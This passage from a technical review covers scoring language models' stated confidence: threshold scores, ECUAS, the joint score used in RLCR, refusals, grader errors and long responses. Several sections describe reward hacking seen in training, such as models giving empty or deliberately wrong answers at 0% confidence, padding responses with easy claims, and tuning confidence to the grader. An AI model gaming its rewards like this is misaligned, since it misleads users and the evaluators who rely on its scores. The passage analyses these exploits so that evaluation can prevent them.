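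A fixed threshold can also be criticized as arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues say that the 50% threshold of the net score isn't right for every use, though it is arguably better than the 0% threshold of plain accuracy. With the net score's penalty of 1, model A scores 0.45 and model B scores 0.40. With a penalty of 0.8, A scores 0.455 and B scores 0.46, so the ranking reverses. Telling both models the penalty makes the comparison fair, but the result may still be irrelevant to a user for whom errors are more or less harmful than the evaluator assumed.

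Having to choose weights therefore seems a poor reason to reject either method. The choice is a judgment about users, and evaluators should state their choice and show whether a reasonable alternative would change the ranking.

### Choosing the weights with ECUAS

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, propose a family of scores that makes this choice explicit. The name stands for "expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems", which are systems that give an answer with a measure of uncertainty. The scores use the costs from Chow's rule, where an error costs 1 and rejecting an answer costs γ, so the threshold is t = 1 − γ.

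If the evaluator knows γ, the penalty for rejecting relative to the penalty for an error, the score uses that value alone. Otherwise, the score averages over γ with weights proportional to γⁿ⁻¹, and the evaluator chooses n. At n = 1, every value of γ has the same weight. At n = 0, smaller values of γ get more weight, which emphasizes high confidence thresholds. When n is very large, almost all the weight falls where rejecting is about as bad as an error, so the score approaches the plain error rate.

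When the number of possible answers is very large, as with free text, the loss at n = 1 is (1 − q)² for a correct answer and 1 + q² for a wrong one, which is 1 minus the joint score. At n = 0, the loss is 1 − q for a correct answer and 1 − q − ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which is 1 minus BAS. The two scores therefore differ only in the value of n.

| ECUAS (lower is better) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
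| n = 0 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| n = 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| n = 2 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| n = 128 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The models' ranking changes at about n = 0.6. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences, and that setting favors Model A.

Their experiments show a similar reversal. They graded answers to 455 trivia questions by hand and compared several ways of getting a confidence figure. For Gemini 2.5 Flash at n = 1, written confidence had a slightly lower loss than the probability of the generated text (0.113 against 0.121), but at n = 0 its loss was much higher (0.503 against 0.213).

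The size of that second gap, like that of very negative BAS results, depends heavily on how the calculation treated reports of 100%. Only about 27 of the answers with written confidence were wrong, and their average loss must have equaled that of a wrong answer stated at more than 99.8%.

An evaluator can use two parameters for more control over how thresholds are weighted. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which concerns AI agents' predictions of whether they will complete a task, weights each threshold t in proportion to tᵅ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵝ⁻¹. ECUAS for free text is the special case with α = 1 and β = n. The paper recommends making α smaller relative to β, which puts more weight on low thresholds, to penalize overconfidence. For probabilities in the middle of the range, this penalizes underconfidence more. With α = 1, β = 2 and a true probability of 50%, stating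 10% adds more than three times as much expected loss as stating 90%. Evaluators should therefore test their parameters on a few cases to see which errors they penalize.

Flores and colleagues prefer a plain range of thresholds because practitioners can't easily justify the parameters of a smooth distribution. A doctor can say that no patient would demand 50% certainty of cancer before accepting a biopsy, but would struggle to say whether n should be 0.5 or 0.7, a choice that would determine whether Model A or Model B ranks higher.

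### Prompts that do not mention a threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users seldom state a threshold. This is a serious objection to open rubrics, because a model may behave differently when the prompt contains a scoring rule. In their SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5's average score with a penalty of 1 was 0.05 on the plain questions and 0.18 when the prompt stated the rule. The 0.18 reflects what the model can do when told how much errors matter, so an ordinary user would get something closer to 0.05.

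Users rarely ask for a percentage either, so the objection also applies to most evaluations of stated confidence. Both methods are more realistic when a company builds a product on a model, because the company can write a threshold into the model's standing instructions, or have its software request a confidence figure and hide answers below a cutoff, without users having to think about it.

Kalai and colleagues also compare models to students, who guess more on exams than in everyday life because they know when they are being tested. By this analogy, current benchmarks always keep models under exam conditions, and an openly stated rubric at least lets a model distinguish an exam from ordinary use. This is a good reason to state the rule when the purpose is to stop rewarding guesses.

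UtilityBench comes close to testing whether a model is also careful when nobody mentions a penalty. When Lei and colleagues told models to consider the risk of each question before answering, DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose from 0.606 to 0.749, but Qwen3.7 Plus's barely changed, from 0.663 to 0.666. A simple hint about refusing raised Qwen3.7 Plus to 0.768, so it could do better but did not do so by assessing the risk itself. A low score on such a test is also harder to interpret than one under an open rubric, because the model may have misjudged its chance of being right, or it may have judged that chance correctly and disagreed with the evaluator about the harm.

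## Scoring confidence in an answer the model chose itself

A weather forecaster has no influence over whether it rains, but a language model that states its confidence in its own answer has chosen the event whose probability it reports. The proofs that the Brier and log scores are strictly proper treat that event as given, so they show which confidence is best for a particular answer, but not which answer the model should give.

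A model that honestly reports a probability p of being correct has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 as well as at p = 1. A model that doesn't know who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 can therefore write "Napoleon, 0%". The answer is certain to be wrong, so the confidence is exactly right and the Brier loss is zero. A serious attempt with a 60% chance of being right, reported as 60%, has an expected loss of 0.24.

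Even among serious answers, the Brier loss favors less likely ones over the model's best guess. Suppose a model gives one name a 60% chance of being right and another 30%. If it reports these probabilities honestly, its expected loss is 0.24 with the first name and 0.21 with the second. Expected loss is highest at a probability of 50%, and if only one answer can be correct, no other answer's probability is closer to 50% than that of the best guess. The best guess therefore always has the highest expected loss, or ties for it. The same holds for the log score, whose expected loss under honest reporting also peaks at 50% and falls symmetrically on either side.

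Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each output a numerical reward and making highly rewarded outputs more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model with 63% accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and trained it further with the Brier loss alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which brought its accuracy to 0% and its Brier score to a perfect 0.

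In another run, they applied the Brier loss only to the text in which the model assessed and stated its confidence, and accuracy stayed at 62%. Restricting the loss this way puts the model in the weather forecaster's position, because training no longer rewards it for choosing an answer that is easy to predict.

Benchmarks that rank models by Brier score alone have the same weakness. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as the main measure for 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. A model that could rule out one option on every question would get a perfect score by choosing that option at 0% confidence. The leading models do not appear to have done this. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which tied for the best Brier score, also had the highest accuracy, at 83%. Publishing accuracy alongside the Brier score makes it easy to spot a model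 that uses this exploit on most questions.

### The joint score's incentive theorem

Damani and colleagues fix this by adding a reward for correct answers. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the joint score as the training reward.

Their theorem assumes that each answer the model could give has some probability p of being correct. It then makes two claims:

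- For any given answer, the expected joint score is highest when q = p.
- Among answers with honestly reported confidence, the expected joint score is highest for the answer with the greatest p.

The proof is short. Stating q earns 2q − q² if the answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong, so the expected score is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the score otherwise, which proves the first claim. An honest report therefore scores p² on average, and any other report scores less. Since p² rises with p between 0 and 1, no report on a less probable answer can match an honest report on the most probable one, which proves the second claim.

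In the example above, the name with a 60% chance earns 0.36, the name with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and "Napoleon, 0%" earns nothing.

The theorem describes the best possible output, but training may not reach it. The curve p² is nearly flat close to zero. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected joint score, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925. If the score were accuracy alone, each improvement would add 0.05. The joint score therefore gives a model little reward for progress on questions that it almost always gets wrong. This may partly explain why *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports lower accuracy on mathematics problems after RLCR training (54.8%) than after training for correctness alone (56.9%).

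### How much weight the calibration term can carry

The theorem depends on the relative weight of the two parts of the joint score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the reward subtracts k times a strictly proper loss. If p rises slightly, the expected reward of an honest report changes in proportion to the difference between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer at that confidence. The honest q changes too, but this has no first-order effect because q is already at its best value. The difference is smallest near 0% confidence, because a correct answer earns more as q rises and a wrong one earns less.

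The reward therefore encourages the most probable answer at every level of p if a correct answer at almost 0% confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer at the same confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this condition in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and call the exploitation of rewards that fail it "confidence reward hacking".

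With the Brier loss, a correct answer at 0% confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0. The reward passes the test only if k is at most 1, so the joint score already gives calibration the largest safe weight. In general, an honest answer earns

p − kp(1 − p) = p(1 − k + kp),

which is negative when p is below 1 − 1/k. A known-wrong answer at 0% confidence earns zero, so with the Brier term doubled it beats any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. An answer with a 40% chance, for example, earns 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average.

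With a log penalty of unit weight, an honest answer scores p minus the entropy on average. At p = 0.6 this is 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, and it doesn't reach zero until p is about 65%. The table shows how far the problem extends for other weights. The last column gives the largest average gain a model can get on one question by replacing an honest answer with a known-wrong one at 0% confidence.

| Calibration term | Weight | A known-wrong answer wins when p is below | Largest expected gain |
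|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | never | 0 |
| Brier | 1.5 | 33% | 0.04 |
| Brier | 2 | 50% | 0.125 |
| Log | 1 | 65% | 0.31 |
| Log | 0.5 | 31% | 0.06 |
| Log | 0.2 | 1.8% | 0.001 |
| Log | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.000005 |

No positive weight makes the log score completely safe. The log loss for a correct answer grows without limit as q approaches 0, so for any weight, the loss cancels out the 1 point for being right at some low confidence. A small weight only moves that confidence closer to zero. At a weight of 0.2, the model would still score higher on average by giving a known-wrong answer than by guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The gain is only about a thousandth of a point, though, so the flaw may be too small to affect training.

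Damani and colleagues summarize the requirement as a bounded scoring rule, but only the loss for correct answers at low confidence has to be bounded. Their printed proof has two sign errors, although its final condition is correct. Under the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, but BAS still meets the condition because correct and wrong answers both score 0 at 0% confidence.

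Limiting the range of stated confidence helps only if the weight is small enough. If q must stay between 1% and 99%, a log penalty of unit weight still fails the test, and the largest safe weight is 1/ln 99, or about 0.22. Tan and colleagues used a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, which is safe for confidences above 1/203. Their experiments allowed no confidence below 1/202, so the models had no incentive to answer wrongly.

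The limit on the weight also applies to a model that gives several answers at once. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) give a set of K answers, such as three possible diagnoses, 1 point for each correct answer, minus the average of the K Brier scores. Each answer's Brier score therefore has a weight of 1/K, well within the limit.

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model under several of these rewards. One of their datasets was a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, so some questions lacked information the model needed. The model's accuracy after training was as follows:

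| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Joint score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus the log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 times the log loss | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The results closely match the theory. Both unsafe rewards lowered accuracy, and the larger drop came with the log loss, which offers the larger gain from a wrong answer. With the Brier term doubled, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Tan and colleagues warn that this selective behaviour could go unnoticed if overall accuracy rose during training.

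The size of the effect varied with the data. On DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, another set, doubling the Brier term changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, even though the model got only about a third of the hard questions right. A model can earn more from an unsafe reward by answering wrongly, but training doesn't always lead it to do so.

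Damani and colleagues also had mixed results with the unit-weight log penalty. In a toy task, a model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with hidden probabilities and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer, "−1", at 0% confidence. The model did so almost every time under the log version, while under the joint score it made real predictions and got 34% right. On HotpotQA, the log version reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% for the joint score, with no sign of deliberate errors. But every question came with all the paragraphs needed to answer it, so deliberate errors confined to harder questions might not have shown up.

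### Why threshold scoring has no such flaw

Under threshold scoring, answering scores (p − t)/(1 − t) on average, or p − t on the scale that Terven and colleagues use. Both expressions increase with p at every threshold, so a model that answers does best by giving its most probable answer. Abstaining scores 0 and an answer the model knows is wrong scores −t/(1 − t), so a deliberate error never beats abstaining and does worse whenever t is above zero.

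Any weighted average of threshold scores keeps this property, and the joint score is such an average. Tan and colleagues also prove the converse for smooth rewards. Every smooth, proper reward without the exploit is a weighted average of threshold scores, plus one constant for correct answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones.

The Brier loss alone measures regret about the answer the model gave, not the points it could have earned with a better one. A confidence of 0% in "Napoleon" withholds it at every threshold, which is the best decision for that answer, so the regret is zero. Doubling the Brier term subtracts this regret a second time, which brings the flaw back.

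Threshold scoring, however, gives no reward for improvements below the threshold. At t = 0.9, a model that raises its chance of being right from 20% to 80% should abstain both before and after, and it scores 0 both times. The same improvement raises the joint score from 0.04 to 0.64.

### How to score a refusal

A model can give a deliberately wrong answer without stating anything false. Near the end of training under unsafe rewards, Tan and colleagues' model sometimes replied "Unknown" with confidence 0. To a reader, this is an ordinary abstention, and much better than a wrong answer such as "Napoleon". An evaluator who grades confidence still has to score it, and that score affects what a model can gain by refusing to answer.

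In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model has a 95% chance of being right on 40, 60% on 30 and 20% on 30. The table gives its average scores if it reports these chances honestly whenever it answers. "Dropped" means the evaluator leaves refusals out of the average, and "at 0%" means the evaluator counts each refusal as a wrong answer with q = 0.

| Policy | Brier loss, dropped | Brier loss, at 0% | Joint score, dropped | Joint score, at 0% |
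|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Refuse the 30 with p of 60% | 0.096 | 0.067 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Answer only the 40 with p of 95% | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Refuse everything | no score | 0 | no score | 0 |

Leaving refusals out of the average lets a model raise its score by answering only the questions it finds easy, even under the joint score. Under the Brier loss, refusing helps most when p is near 50%, so a model would refuse a question it has a 60% chance of getting right before one it has a 20% chance of getting right. Counting each refusal as a wrong answer with 0% confidence removes the incentive to refuse under the joint score, but under the Brier loss it gives a perfect score to a model that refuses every question.

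Dropping abstentions can still be reasonable if the evaluator reports them separately. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes reporting a Brier or log score on committed answers only, alongside a threshold score and the abstention rate. The threshold score measures whether abstaining was worthwhile, and the proper score measures the quality of the model's confidence in the remaining answers. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II*, also leave abstentions out of their calibration measure, because two other parts of their overall score already count them.

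An evaluator who wants to treat refusals as 0% confidence should assign that value directly. Şenol and colleagues told models to report a confidence of 0 after giving no answer, but the share of abstentions in which they did so ranged from 7% to 80% across models, with a median of 36%. In some cases where a model reported high confidence, it seems to have meant that abstaining was right. If an evaluator took a reported confidence of 90% literally and marked the refusal wrong, the reply would get a joint score of −0.81 despite making no false claim.

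ConfidenceBench treats a refusal as a randomly chosen option with 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this because leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better. But the expected Brier loss of a random choice is 0.1875, which is lower than that of any honest answer with p between 25% and 75%, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would still do better by refusing. Under the joint score, a refusal treated this way would get 0.0625, and the model could always do at least as well by picking the likeliest of the four options. The method doesn't carry over to free-text questions, because a random answer to one is almost certain to be wrong.

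An evaluator can also try to prevent refusals. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes telling the model never to abstain, then asking in a second turn how likely its answer is to be correct. If this works, all models answer the same questions. The model also answers before the request for confidence, so if it doesn't expect that request, it has no reason to choose a wrong answer. However, the results include guesses that users would normally never see, and they don't show when the model would have declined.

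For a single ranking, the joint score with refusals at 0 seems the safest of these choices, though refusing never scores better than an honest guess, even at low confidence. An evaluator who wants the model to refuse when p is below t can give each refusal t² points, because an honest answer earns p². If t is 0.75, a refusal earns 0.5625, so the model should refuse at p = 0.6, where answering earns 0.36, and answer at p = 0.8, where answering earns 0.64.

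Some refusals have nothing to do with uncertainty. Most refusals in ConfidenceBench were on questions about exact words in well-known texts, and most of those happened because the model declined to reproduce copyrighted material. Scoring these as 25% guesses treats a policy as a lack of knowledge. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* excludes safety refusals from its scoring for a similar reason.

On a question that lacks necessary information, "not enough information" may be the correct answer. If the grader accepts it, the model can reasonably state a high confidence in it. Tan and colleagues leave open whether training should encourage that reply or a speculative answer with confidence near 0%. An evaluator has to decide before grading whether the reply counts as an answer, because at 100% confidence it earns a joint score of 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.

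## Free-text answers, grading errors and long responses

When a model has to choose A, B, C or D, it is easy to tell whether a reply counts as an answer. The evaluator can also read the probability the model gives each letter, and because the four probabilities add up to 1, a Brier or log score can grade the whole distribution. Free-text questions have no fixed list of answers. "Michio Sugeno", "Prof. Sugeno" and "It went to Michio Sugeno" all name the same winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, but a language model gives each string its own probability, and none of the three is the probability that Sugeno won.

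### One claim, many strings

*Surface Form Competition* (2021) named this problem after its mechanism, in which strings that express the same idea compete for probability. In an example from *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the correct option is "whirlpool bath", but the model also puts probability on "bath" and "bathtub", which are not listed. That can leave "puddle", a wrong option, as the most probable one listed. The competition cannot change which option ranks first if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

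The same problem distorts scores. Suppose a model gives the Sugeno claim 60% probability, split evenly over three wordings, and the evaluator applies the log score to the reference wording alone. The loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 instead of −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Another model that gives the claim only 30% but always words it like the reference has a loss of 1.20 and ranks higher.

The Brier score for a full distribution can't be computed for free-text answers, because it needs the squared probability of every possible string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of ten tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ strings. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the log score is the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the string that occurred, which is the main reason developers train language models with it. They make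 training with the Brier score possible by applying it to each next token separately, but the model still learns probabilities of wordings.

### Confidence in claims instead of strings

The simplest solution is to ask the model for one confidence in the answer it gives. The event is then "the grader marks this answer correct", which has two outcomes however many ways the answer can be phrased. This loses information about the alternatives. If a model answers "Sugeno, 60%", we can't tell whether the other 40% belongs to one other name or is spread over fifty. A doctor choosing which test to order would want to know this about the possible diagnoses.

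A model can also list several candidate answers, each with its own confidence. Puri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to list three. For a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, one of its outputs was tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The table compares this model with one trained to give a single answer and a confidence, which they sampled three times to get three answers as well. DDXPlus asks for diagnoses, several of which may be right. The HotpotQA version lacks one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, and MBPP consists of short programming tasks.

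| Dataset | Trained to give | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of a single answer | Brier score of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.24 |
| DDXPlus | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.16 |
| HotpotQA | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.22 |
| MBPP | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| MBPP | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.38 |

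The sets contained more correct answers on all three datasets, but on DDXPlus the first answer in the set was right less often than the one-answer model's answer. This may be partly because the reward for sets doesn't favor putting the best candidate first.

On HotpotQA, the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, leaving no probability for the case where all three candidates were wrong, although fewer than 30% of its sets of three candidates contained the right answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls the probability that belongs outside the declared meanings "unexpressed mass". An evaluator could ask for it directly by adding a line for "none of these". When only one answer can be right, the three candidates and the remainder then form a complete distribution, which an ordinary Brier score can grade.

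Averaging the Brier score over candidates is less safe, because unlikely candidates that are given low confidence have small losses. On HotpotQA, the three-answer model's average was 0.12 over all candidates, compared with 0.22 for the first candidate alone. Adding more such candidates would lower the average further.

### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

An evaluator can also sample many answers to the same question and group them by meaning. Suppose ten samples contain "Michio Sugeno", "M. Sugeno" and "Prof. Sugeno" twice each, "Lotfi Zadeh" three times and "John Hopfield" once. Zadeh is the most common string, with 30% of the samples, but Sugeno is the most common answer, with 60%, when the three versions of his name are counted together.

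Sorting answers by meaning requires a model. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a classifier predicts whether one text implies another. An answer joins an existing group if it and the group's representative imply each other, and otherwise it starts a new group. The probability of a meaning is then the sum of the probabilities of the strings in its group. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead converts answers into vectors and groups those whose similarity exceeds 0.75, a cutoff chosen with the help of native speakers. The two-way test puts "April 1912" and "1912" in different groups, because the first implies the second but not the reverse, even if the grader would accept either.

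Many researchers summarize the groups by their entropy, called semantic entropy, which is low when most samples share a meaning. It ranks questions by uncertainty, but it isn't a probability of being correct, so it needs further calibration before it can be used in a Brier score or compared with a threshold t. The share of samples in the largest group can be used directly for both. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses that share as the confidence and checks whether the group's meaning is correct.

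Small samples inflate the share because the evaluator picks whichever group is largest. If a model is evenly split between two meanings, the larger group in ten samples will have 62% of them on average. More fundamentally, the share measures consistency, not correctness. A model that gives the same false name every time gets 100%, and Terven and colleagues note that no method based on agreement can detect errors of this kind. A Brier score would at least penalize the 100%, but a program that filters answers by agreement would accept the false name.

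### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that depends on where all of a model's probability goes, including the part on "I don't know". With its default settings, the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

(c − w)(1 − k),

where c is the probability on the correct option, w is the total on the wrong options and k is the probability on "I don't know". Suppose two models both put 40% on the correct option. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", for a score of −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", for a score of 0.12. Accuracy treats the two alike.

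The score requires a probability for every option and for abstaining. Burns obtained these for six small models on 12 benchmarks by computing the likelihood of each listed answer and of an added "I don't know" response. In free text, c would be the total probability of all wordings of the right answer, and k the total probability of all ways of declining. An evaluator could estimate both by grouping sampled responses, but would have to grade every group instead of one answer.

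Wording matters even with fixed options. Llama 3.2 3B never ranked the correct answer first on COPA, which has only two options per question. Burns attributes this to the model failing to follow the adjusted format. The model most likely gave the added response the highest probability almost every time, which need not reflect doubt about the question.

DCS is not a proper scoring rule, and Burns says this is intentional. Suppose a question has two options and a model is 60% sure of one. If it reports 60% and 40%, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it reports 100% for that option, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. The same holds whenever the model is more than 50% sure of an option, so a model that optimized DCS would answer as it does under a 50% threshold, and its probabilities would show only which option it favors. Calibration concerns frequencies over groups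 of questions, which exist even when each question has a settled answer, contrary to Burns's argument that frequencies are meaningless for such questions.

A model can also score below zero even if it would choose the right option every time. For example, a model that puts 40% on the right option and 20% on each of three wrong ones scores −0.2. All six models scored below zero on half of the benchmarks, which Burns interprets as a tendency to hallucinate, but negative scores alone don't establish this.

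### When the grader makes mistakes

A single confidence in the given answer avoids the problem of many wordings by passing it to the grader, who has to recognize them all. The correctness probability p therefore depends on the grader as well as on r, the chance that the answer is actually true. If the grader rejects a true answer with probability a and accepts a false one with probability b, then

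p = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b = b + (1 − a − b)r.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use the same formula in a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders. If the grader never accepts a false answer, p can't exceed 1 − a, even for a model that is always right. Under a threshold score, answering pays when p is above t. As long as a + b is below 1, this means

r > (t − b)/(1 − a − b).

The table gives this break-even value of r for several graders. The last two rows use error rates that Gupta and Joshi report for a rule-based checker and a language model, both grading answers to the mathematics problems in MATH-500.

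| Grader | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Accepts 5% of false answers | 47.4% | 73.7% | 89.5% |
| Rejects 5% of true answers | 52.6% | 78.9% | 94.7% |
| Rejects 10% of true answers | 55.6% | 83.3% | never pays |
| Rule-based checker: rejects 10.4%, accepts 0% | 55.8% | 83.7% | never pays |
| Language model: rejects 16.2%, accepts 33.6% | 32.7% | 82.5% | never pays |

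At t = 0.9, false rejections do far more damage than false acceptances, because each one turns a gain of 1 point into a loss of 9. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers, a model that is certain and right only breaks even on average. Keeping the break-even confidence within one percentage point of 0.9 requires a grader that rejects at most about 1.1% of correct answers.

Many automatic graders are much worse than that. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics recognize 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the reference answer in language, formatting or notation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) likewise reports that exact-match rules tend to reject valid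 answers, while language-model graders tend to give too much credit. There are exceptions, such as a trained grading model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

The language model in the last row distorts the incentive in both directions. At t = 0.5, it makes answering worthwhile once the chance of being right reaches one in three. At any threshold below 0.336, even an answer with no chance of being right has a positive expected score.

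### Predicting the grader

A strictly proper score never discourages answering in this way, but it rewards the model for reporting p, the chance that the grader marks the answer correct. If the grader rejects 5% of correct answers, a model that is certain of its answer should state 95% confidence. With the language-model grader in the table, it should state 84% for an answer it knows is true and 34% for one it knows is false. The model therefore learns to predict the grader's verdict, and its stated confidence misleads users who read it as the chance that the answer is true.

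Grading errors lower the joint score less, though. Suppose a model is always right and always states 100%, but the grader wrongly rejects 5% of its answers. Its joint score falls from 1 to 0.90, its threshold score at t = 0.9 falls from 1 to 0.5, and its average log loss becomes infinite.

If a and b are known and apply equally to every question, a user can also recover the probability r that an answer is true from the stated confidence q, using r = (q − b)/(1 − a − b). No such formula can recover an answer that the model withheld. But error rates are rarely uniform. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that works without reference answers and rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Under this grader, a model would score best by stating about 51% confidence on a hard problem that it had certainly solved, and no single formula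 would correct its stated confidence on both easy and hard problems.

Grading errors affect comparisons between systems less predictably. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses that an exact-match rule had graded. They judged 40 of those marked wrong to be correct, and confirmed all 64 marked correct. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so these counts don't give an overall error rate. With the reviewed grades, their learned answer filter's lead over the original filter on TriviaQA barely changed, from 0.0183 to 0.0180 points per question. On NQ-Open, the learned filter's score rose from −0.012 to −0.004, closer to the zero that a model gets for always abstaining.

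Grading errors can change which confidence measures rank best. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, had people grade answers from four small models to 300 questions, ranked seven confidence measures by AUROC, and repeated the ranking with automatic graders. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA, the best measure under human grading was how rarely other samples contradicted the answer, and the worst was the plain entropy of the samples. Under the least accurate automatic graders, the best measure fell to an average rank of 6.3 out of seven and the worst rose to 1.3. The most informative measures generally suffered most, because they more reliably give correct answers high confidence and are penalized when those answers are marked wrong.

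Ilia and Aziz also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used automatic graders, only 14 had checked them against human judgment. Checking a sample of rejected answers by hand takes little work compared with running the evaluation, and an evaluator can't sensibly choose a high threshold without it.

### Long responses

A biography or a mathematical derivation contains many claims, and an evaluator can grade them together or one by one. Grading them together is strict because one false claim makes the whole response wrong. If a response makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 60%. At t = 0.75, the model should withhold the whole response, even though two such responses would contain only about one error between them. A single confidence of 60% would be accurate, but the reader couldn't use it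 to decide which claim to check.

Grading claim by claim keeps that detail but rewards padding. Suppose a response makes one difficult claim with a 60% chance of being true, and the model adds nine easy claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. If the model states these probabilities exactly, the average scores change as follows.

| Score per claim | Difficult claim alone | With nine easy claims |
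|---|---|---|
| Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Joint score | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score, t = 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.80 |

The model has no more information about the question in the last column. Summing the scores instead of averaging them doesn't help, because each easy claim then adds almost a full point under the joint or threshold score. Neither method prevents this, since both score whatever claims the model makes.

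The evaluator can remove most of the incentive by listing in advance the facts a good response should contain. Omitting a listed fact then counts as an abstention, a true claim that isn't on the list scores zero, and a false claim loses points anywhere in the response. A long response is then scored like a set of short answers, but the evaluator has to write a list for every question.

### Training confidence for each claim

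Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to state a confidence for every step of a mathematical solution. The model also wrote a short reason for any doubt. Deleting a doubtful step would often leave a solution that made no sense, so their design displays the whole solution and highlights the steps whose confidence is below the user's threshold.

The training data contained correct final answers but no labels for individual steps. Wu, Liu and colleagues therefore combined the step confidences into one overall confidence and applied the joint score to it. One version multiplied them, which is right if the errors are independent and the final answer is correct only when every step is. Ten steps at 80% then give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the response is wrong, 11% is a good overall confidence, even though 80% may be far too high for its individual steps. The other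 version used the lowest step confidence, so the overall confidence can be 11% only if the model gives at least one step 11%.

They tested the models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very difficult problems, and used GPT-5 to judge whether each step was correct. Their main measure, the gain, compares the ratio of correct to wrong steps when the system flags doubtful steps, taken over all thresholds, with the ratio when it flags nothing. They report the logarithm of the gain, so zero means no improvement. The last column gives the Brier score that results from using the overall accuracy as the confidence for every step.

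| Model | Steps correct | Gain | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 55.8% | 0.027 | 0.617 | 0.419 | 0.247 |
| Trained with the product | 49.7% | 0.183 | 0.741 | 0.305 | 0.250 |
| Trained with the minimum | 53.7% | 0.301 | 0.788 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.019 | 0.719 | 0.104 | 0.097 |

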